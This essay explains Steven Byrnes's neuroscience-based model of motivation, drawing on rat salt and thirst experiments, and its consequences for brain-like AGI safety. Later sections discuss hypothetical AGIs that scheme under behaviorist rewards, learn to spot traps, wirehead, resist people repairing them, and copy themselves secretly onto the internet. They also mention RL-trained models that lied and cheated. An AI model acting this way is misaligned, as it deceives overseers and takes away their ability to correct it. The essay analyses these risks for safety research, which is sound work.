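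Fruit flies show that an array of this kind is at least biologically possible. Byrnes argued in 2021 that fruit flies have many small learning modules that use dopamine as a teaching signal, and he cites some genomic evidence that these circuits share an ancestor with the mammalian forebrain. Shared ancestry, if confirmed, wouldn't show that mammals use their version to predict cortisol or goosebumps.

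### A salt cue and a sugar-water lever

Byrnes also thinks his model explains two experiments on rats that seem to contradict each other. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, they would get a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. The rats turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A lever on the other side signalled sugar solution, and the rats approached and nibbled that lever.

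After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the animals had never been in. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt water. The rats approached it on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored a third lever that had never been paired with anything. Once their salt levels had recovered, they lost much of their attraction to the salt lever.

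This is a problem for a predictor that only stores past values, because every value these rats had stored for the salt lever was bad. Those values would have to change gradually, as the rats tasted salt in the new state.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that other rats did need this kind of experience. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although only the sugar-water would have helped with thirst. Rats that had earlier drunk sugar-water while thirsty pressed the lever much more.

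### Two ways for a need to change a desire

Byrnes explains the difference by separating what the valence predictor has learned from what the Steering Subsystem does with visceral predictions. Thirst is part of the context, so a rat that has drunk sugar-water while thirsty can learn that sugar-water is good when it is thirsty. When it later thinks of pressing the lever to get sugar-water, the valence predictor gives the plan a high score. In a rat without that experience, the predictor hasn't learned to score the plan so highly.

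The salt-deprived rats had no such experience either, but Byrnes thinks they didn't need it. The lever made them expect salt, so a visceral predictor, perhaps one connected with salivation, gave much the same output as before. The Steering Subsystem responded differently to that output because its innate rule treats the prospect of salt as good when the body lacks it, and this rule overrode the bad valence guess.

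There is independent evidence for the innate part. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the activity of rats' dopamine neurons normally fell below baseline when the rats tasted salt, but after sodium depletion it rose sharply, to higher peaks than for sucrose. The neurons were responding to the taste itself, not to a cue for it. Responses to cues can also change quickly. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), Robke, Arbab and colleagues let rats eat until they were full, and found that the dopamine response to a food cue fell before the rats had experienced the cue and the food together while full. But these rats had presumably been full before, so the valence predictor could have learned about fullness in the ordinary way.

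The thirsty rats didn't benefit from an innate rule about drinking. Byrnes's main explanation is that their drink came too long after they pressed the lever. They first had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap, whereas in the salt experiment the squirt came the moment the lever withdrew. He thinks visceral predictions fade over a few seconds or steps, much faster than valence does.

An observation by Balleine supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to the food. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but often opened the flap. The change in hunger immediately affected opening the flap, the last step before the food, but affected lever pressing only after further experience. The smell of food at the flap might have explained this, but a later experiment by the same group confirmed that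 the distance to the outcome mattered.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the enzyme predictor, which was supposed to predict lunch ten minutes ahead. It couldn't do that if visceral predictions fade within seconds. Byrnes conceded in January 2026 that he had oversimplified, and that some visceral predictions in people extend further. That may well be true, but it makes the explanation less precise, because he has no independent way to say how far ahead a given prediction should extend.

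### Dayan and Berridge's alternative

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, offer a different account of the salt experiment. They distinguish model-free learning, which stores how good things have been, from model-based learning, which predicts what will happen and then works out how good that would be. The rats changed their response only to the salt lever, so that lever must have made them expect *saltiness*, not just something bad. Dayan and Berridge conclude that even simple learned responses to cues can be model-based.

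They show the difficulty with an earlier formula, which adjusts a cue's stored value for the state of the body:

V = rκ + γV(s′)

Here κ is a factor for the current bodily state, and the other terms are the same as in the TD formula. The formula can reproduce the sudden change, but the brain has to know which reward is coming to apply the right κ, because salt deficiency should change the value of salt but not of sugar.

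One proposed explanation for the thirsty rats' behaviour is uncertainty. The model-based system may predict that sugar-water should now be good, but with low confidence because the state is new. A stored habit then controls behaviour until the rat has tasted the drink in that state. Predictions about a cue are less uncertain because they don't also depend on whether an action works, so the salt-deprived rats could act at once.

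Although they use different terms, both accounts require the brain to predict which outcome is coming and to combine that prediction with the body's current needs. Byrnes objects to calling an innate rule about salt a "model", because it is nothing like the cortex's learned model of the world. Dayan and Berridge themselves mention that rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned when they become salt-deprived, and suggest that older parts of the brain may do this. That favours something like Byrnes's innate rule. Dayan and Berridge also acknowledge that nobody has yet given a full algorithm for their account.

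Another salt experiment, by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983), fits Byrnes's account well. Their rats lived with two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For some rats, a lever opened the salt door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt door opened by itself. When the experimenters deprived the rats of salt and sealed the doors, both groups pressed the lever equally often, and more than they would have without the deprivation. If the rats had been planning to get salt, the group whose lever had opened the salt door should have pressed more. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that the resulting good valence attached to whatever they thought of doing. But Dayan and Berridge also hold that a cue can increase effort on actions that never produced the outcome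 it predicts, so the result fits both accounts.

Byrnes admits that his framework allows several explanations of the same result. For example, the salt-deprived rats might have been slightly short of salt before, eaten slightly salty food at the time, and generalised from that. In that case the valence predictor alone would explain their behaviour. This isn't his main guess, but something similar seems to have happened with sugar-water. When other researchers used a weaker solution, thirsty rats preferred it without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that it tasted enough like plain water for the rats to know already that it was good for thirst.

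Byrnes lists this literature among his five reasons for believing in the array of predictors, but he doesn't rate such experiments highly as a way to learn about the brain. He prefers studies that trace connections between neurons, or that stimulate or destroy particular neurons and observe what the animal does.

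## How would these predictions produce motivation, and what follows for a brain-like AGI?

In Byrnes's main example of motivation, he is downstairs and feeling cold when he thinks of putting on a cosy sweater, and he spends the next thirty seconds walking upstairs to get it. In his account, the valence guess keeps him walking, since the innate circuits that respond to warmth and soft fabric can't do so before they get input from the sweater. Experience has trained the predictor to give thoughts of the sweater a positive score, and the Steering Subsystem, which has no strong evidence either way, uses that score as the actual valence. Once the sweater is on, the innate circuits override the guess with a signal that corresponds loosely to pleasure.

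The predictor can keep a plan going in this way, but it can't come up with one. In Byrnes's model, the Thought Generator produces plans.

### One cycle of thought

The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought. Byrnes uses "thought" to mean everything the cortex is doing at a given moment, including what the person sees, remembers and plans. The senses and existing knowledge limit which thoughts are possible. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar, but can't think that they are doing it.

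The Thought Assessors then score the thought for valence and everything else they predict, and Byrnes calls the full set of scores the scorecard. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, such as pain and hunger, and issues the actual valence along with any hormones and reflexes. If the valence is positive, the thought gets stronger, starts to control the muscles and brings up further thoughts. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another. The Thought Assessors also learn to correct their scores, and the Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts with high valence more often.

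Byrnes thinks that animals compare plans largely by thinking of them one at a time. He imagines a fish swimming left to its cave when it notices a path on the right to a reef where it often feeds. For perhaps a quarter of a second, it thinks of going to the reef. If that thought has a lower valence than the thought of the cave did, the fish returns to its old plan. He argues that a plan involves activity across so much of the brain that two can't be active at once. He also cites Johnson and Redish (2007), whose recordings from the hippocampus suggest that rats at a fork in a maze imagine first one route and then the other.

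Byrnes told a reader that when the Steering Subsystem accepts the valence guess, basically all the information that determines whether a thought survives comes from the learned part of the brain. Innate drives therefore affect many choices only through what earlier overrides have taught the predictor. They act directly when the Steering Subsystem overrides the guess, either because it detects something itself, such as a taste, or because of another score, as Byrnes thinks happened with the salt-deprived rats.

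### How simple circuits can judge complicated thoughts

A Thought Assessor for crying can learn that the thought of kittens shivering in the cold rain tends to come before tears, just as the golfer's predictor can connect golf with flinching. Byrnes can therefore make himself cry a little by imagining the kittens. The innate circuit doesn't need a concept of a kitten, only a rule for what to do when the crying score is high.

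This solves the wiring problem but loses most of the detail in a thought. A thought about tax law and a thought about a painting could produce the same scores, and the Steering Subsystem would then treat them alike. In Byrnes's more extreme example, someone thinks of surgically altering their own Steering Subsystem. If the thought scores well, the Steering Subsystem will endorse it, because it doesn't understand what the thought means.

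For this reason he objects to describing the two subsystems as rival agents, one rational and the other driven by urges. A hunger striker's wish for freedom depends on innate drives, just as the wish for food does. Without those drives, he argues, nothing would explain why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills.

### How a cake becomes a goal

Byrnes uses prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, to illustrate how people learn desires. When he first tasted it, his innate reaction was much stronger than his Thought Assessors had predicted. The error changed their response to the thought active at the time, which was roughly "myself eating prinsesstårta". From then on, thoughts that included this concept had a positive valence, and two years later, before his birthday, he hinted to his family that he wanted the cake.

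Because the active thought gets the credit, some mistakes are likely. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, when she was actually coming down with the flu. If someone punches Byrnes in the back while he is thinking about a television show, the thought of the blow has to replace the thought of the show before the learning happens, or the show will make him expect back pain. Credit can go only to concepts the learner already has.

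Byrnes supposes that the predictors learn a general pattern early in life, in which idle thoughts about something often come before plans to get it, and plans often come before the thing itself. A definite plan therefore has a higher valence than a daydream, and thoughts tend to move towards action. Someone who likes cake, for example, might go from imagining it to phoning the bakery.

A reader pointed out that imagining the cake should activate the concept of eating it far more than looking up a cash machine to buy eggs for it does, though the errand is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes answered that people can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, so the cortex must contain signals that distinguish them, and the predictor can learn to use those signals. That is plausible, but he admits he has no rigorous model of this step. This is a large gap in a theory of motivation, since planning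 would also make an AGI powerful.

### Wanting something other than reward

Byrnes concludes that a brain-like AGI would pursue whatever its Thought Assessors had come to score highly, and so would not, in general, be trying to maximise its future reward. An agent can know that a plan would bring a large reward and still not want to carry it out. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it because reading about a drug does little to train the Thought Assessors.

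The tenth post of the series, *The technical alignment problem* (2026), divides the resulting danger into outer and inner misalignment. An AGI is *outer-aligned* if its reward function gives high rewards when the AGI does what its designers intended. It is *inner-aligned* if its learned value function agrees with the reward each plan would actually bring. In the circuit, the reward function determines when the Steering Subsystem overrides the valence guess and with what value.

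Inner alignment is difficult because many value functions fit the same history of rewards. If programmers punish an AGI whenever they catch it lying, that history fits both a dislike of lying and a dislike of getting caught. The two differ only in cases the training never covered, and a system good at having new ideas will keep producing such cases.

A more accurate value function is not always better. A perfectly accurate one would give a very high score to the plan of breaking into the reward system and setting the reward to its maximum, which researchers call wireheading. Byrnes expects an AGI that wireheads to be dangerous as well as useless, because it would foresee that people would repair the fault and would try to stop them. Designers therefore need a value function that is accurate about most things but doesn't learn to give this plan a high score.

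The AGI would also keep learning after its designers released it. Byrnes compares the training environment to a childhood home, whose influence fades once the children have lived for years in a distant city. Early on, the AGI would be too incompetent to interfere with its own training. By the time it could interfere, it would have to want people to be able to correct it, and nobody knows how to ensure that it would.

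### Why reward functions that look only at behaviour may fail

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the system visibly does or on the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, including game scores and the learned ratings that companies use to train chatbots. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that any behaviorist reward function would eventually lead a powerful reinforcement learner to scheme, that is, to act cooperatively while looking for a chance to escape control.

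Byrnes takes the case of lying further. Because no monitor catches every violation, the rewards only sometimes favour a motive to follow the rules, but they consistently favour a motive to follow them except when breaking them is safe, so the AGI gradually learns the second motive. In his main example, the AGI behaves well in the laboratory but would like to send a secret copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power, because the copy would help with almost any goal.

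One proposed remedy is to offer the AGI fake opportunities to misbehave and punish it for taking them. Byrnes replies that a prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to be free, and would leave if a riot left the guards dead and the front door open. By analogy, the AGI would learn to recognise traps. The comparison partly assumes its conclusion, because the prisoner wanted freedom before he arrived, whereas the AGI's desires are still forming during training. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the AGI having already broken rules without getting caught and found it rewarding.

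In the comments on the same post, a reader proposed starting with a trustworthy human overseer, then having each aligned assistant help oversee the next, more capable AI. Byrnes accepted this as a valid counterargument and revised the passage, though he rejects the idea for other reasons. In the current version, he concedes that AI assistants might stop a comparably powerful AI from drifting very far, but maintains that they would still miss some violations and so would train the AI to avoid getting caught.

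### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the system is thinking. Byrnes believes people have such rewards. For example, someone alone in bed can think of something funny, laugh and enjoy it, although nothing around them has changed. Byrnes thinks the innate drives behind friendship and morality also work partly by responding to thoughts, and the scorecard gives innate circuits the information they need to respond.

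A reward that depends on thoughts isn't automatically safe. Curiosity is one of the few examples already in use, and Byrnes thinks it makes matters worse, because a curious enough AGI might cover the Earth with computers to study the digits of π. He also accepts that his argument about scheming applies to at least some of these rewards.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes responded to the lack of a safe reward function by adding reward-function design to the research programmes he recommends. He gives it a priority of four stars out of five, or five for work aimed narrowly at alignment. Researchers have put much more effort into maximising rewards than into deciding what to reward. Existing ideas include curiosity, extra rewards for intermediate steps, and inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. Byrnes hopes for dozens more ideas, and for progress in working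 out how human social instincts work.

### Choosing what the predictors predict

An AGI would not need predictors of goosebumps, but its programmers could add a predictor for anything they can supply a training signal for. Byrnes suggests some for safety, such as one that predicts whether a plan is helpful, and perhaps some for the task itself, such as one that predicts whether a plan will reduce global warming. He would also consider adding 30,000 more, one for every word in the dictionary, purely for monitoring.

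Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because it would give programmers answers to a fixed list of questions about a thought without explaining the thought itself. But if each innate drive had its own value predictor, they could see that a plan appealed to the AGI because of curiosity, not because it would help anyone, even if they couldn't understand the plan.

They could also change how much each drive counts, which would immediately change the AGI's desires. Nausea has a similar effect on people, making even ordering a cake for next week feel unpleasant. Byrnes compares this to a car's steering wheel, though he isn't sure how best to use it. He agrees that an AGI with long-term goals would want to take control of the wheel.

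The training signals are a harder problem. Programmers could show the AGI labelled videos of people deceiving each other, but it might learn to dislike seeing Alice deceive Bob without becoming reluctant to deceive people itself. If they label the AGI's own actions instead, they run into the problem of undetected lies again. Adding up the scores would also be risky, since one enormous score could outweigh failures on all the others.

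Even a correct label might not be enough. Suppose the AGI comes to value "human flourishing". In its world-model, that concept is a loose set of associations, and the outcome that best matches them might be an endless game of *The Sims* with no real people left. Byrnes would like the AGI to stop or ask for clarification when a plan stretches its concepts too far, but an AGI that stopped too often would be useless, and its makers would be tempted to make it less cautious. He published a simple plan along these lines in 2023 and says only that it might turn out all right, as far as he knows.

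### How much depends on the long-term predictor

Most of these warnings would apply even if the brain had no long-term predictor. Any agent that learns a value function from reward can come to value the wrong thing, because more than one value function fits its experience. Byrnes says the extra predictors and adjustable drives would work in any system with a learned critic and several kinds of reward. Little here depends on the choice between the switch and the adder.

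His account of human motivation depends more on the details. It needs predictors of bodily reactions that respond to learned concepts, and innate circuits that use those predictions to override valence. Without them, he would need another explanation of how the genome makes people care about each other, and would lose his main biological model for rewards that depend on thoughts.

### What if AGI comes from language models?

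Large language models could make the comparison with the brain irrelevant by reaching AGI first. In January 2026 Byrnes argued in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that people impressed by exam results were overlooking how much the models could not do. His test was to found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, and he wrote that the models of the time fell "wildly, comically short". He also held that they can't really do what human societies have done, which is to figure things out beyond what people already know.

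The second claim looks much weaker at the end of 2026. AI systems have proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In an undated comment, Byrnes says he means the ability to learn an unfamiliar domain on the fly, and that almost no single task can test for it because the AI might already have learned how to do the task. An open problem comes closer to testing this than most tasks do because no one knew the solution, although the model may already have learned the field well. The company test is still fair, but it takes years, so no model released in 2026 could have passed it yet.

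Byrnes's concern about reward functions may hold even if he is wrong about language models. He thinks that imitating human text made the models of 2025 relatively safe, and that further reinforcement learning gradually weakens this effect. He notes that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated. If future models get most of their competence from such training, he expects the argument about scheming to apply equally to them. How far the argument applies would then depend on how companies train their models rather than on how closely the models resemble brains.

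### Could interpretability solve the problem?

If researchers could read an AGI's thoughts directly, they might not need a perfect reward function. Byrnes supports work on this but doubts that it would be enough. Some knowledge may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if researchers could understand any single entry in the AGI's world-model, they would have millions to check. The AGI would also keep learning, so they would have to keep pausing it to check again, and less careful competitors would skip these pauses.

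Byrnes's own proposal partly answers the point about millions of entries, because a trained predictor can score every thought automatically. But the predictor measures only what its designers thought to include, and its scores can be wrong for the unfamiliar plans that matter most. The objections about constant change and competition would also apply to a language model that kept learning while in use.

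### Who has taken up the account?

Most of the interest has come from people who work on AI safety. A contributor to Asterisk praised the two-part scheme. The neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired interviewed Byrnes in October 2022, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, covered brain-like AGI in an episode of its own podcast. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, endorses his view of the problem more than his circuit. It cites him in explaining that nobody can yet make an AI safe by raising it like a child, because researchers don't know how to build a brain-like AGI and AIs lack the mechanisms that help people acquire social norms.

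Another alignment researcher has used Byrnes's framework to argue for studying how the brain computes empathy and other people's beliefs. John Wentworth, who studies whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, disagreed with Byrnes about whether human values can be separated from the rest of human reasoning. Byrnes thinks people work out whether to care about a new kind of being, such as a simulated person, with the same mental processes they use to work out anything else, so an AI that did this in a human way would need human-like drives. Wentworth tentatively expects that whatever generates human values can be separated. If so, an AI could consult a model of those values without having human drives itself.
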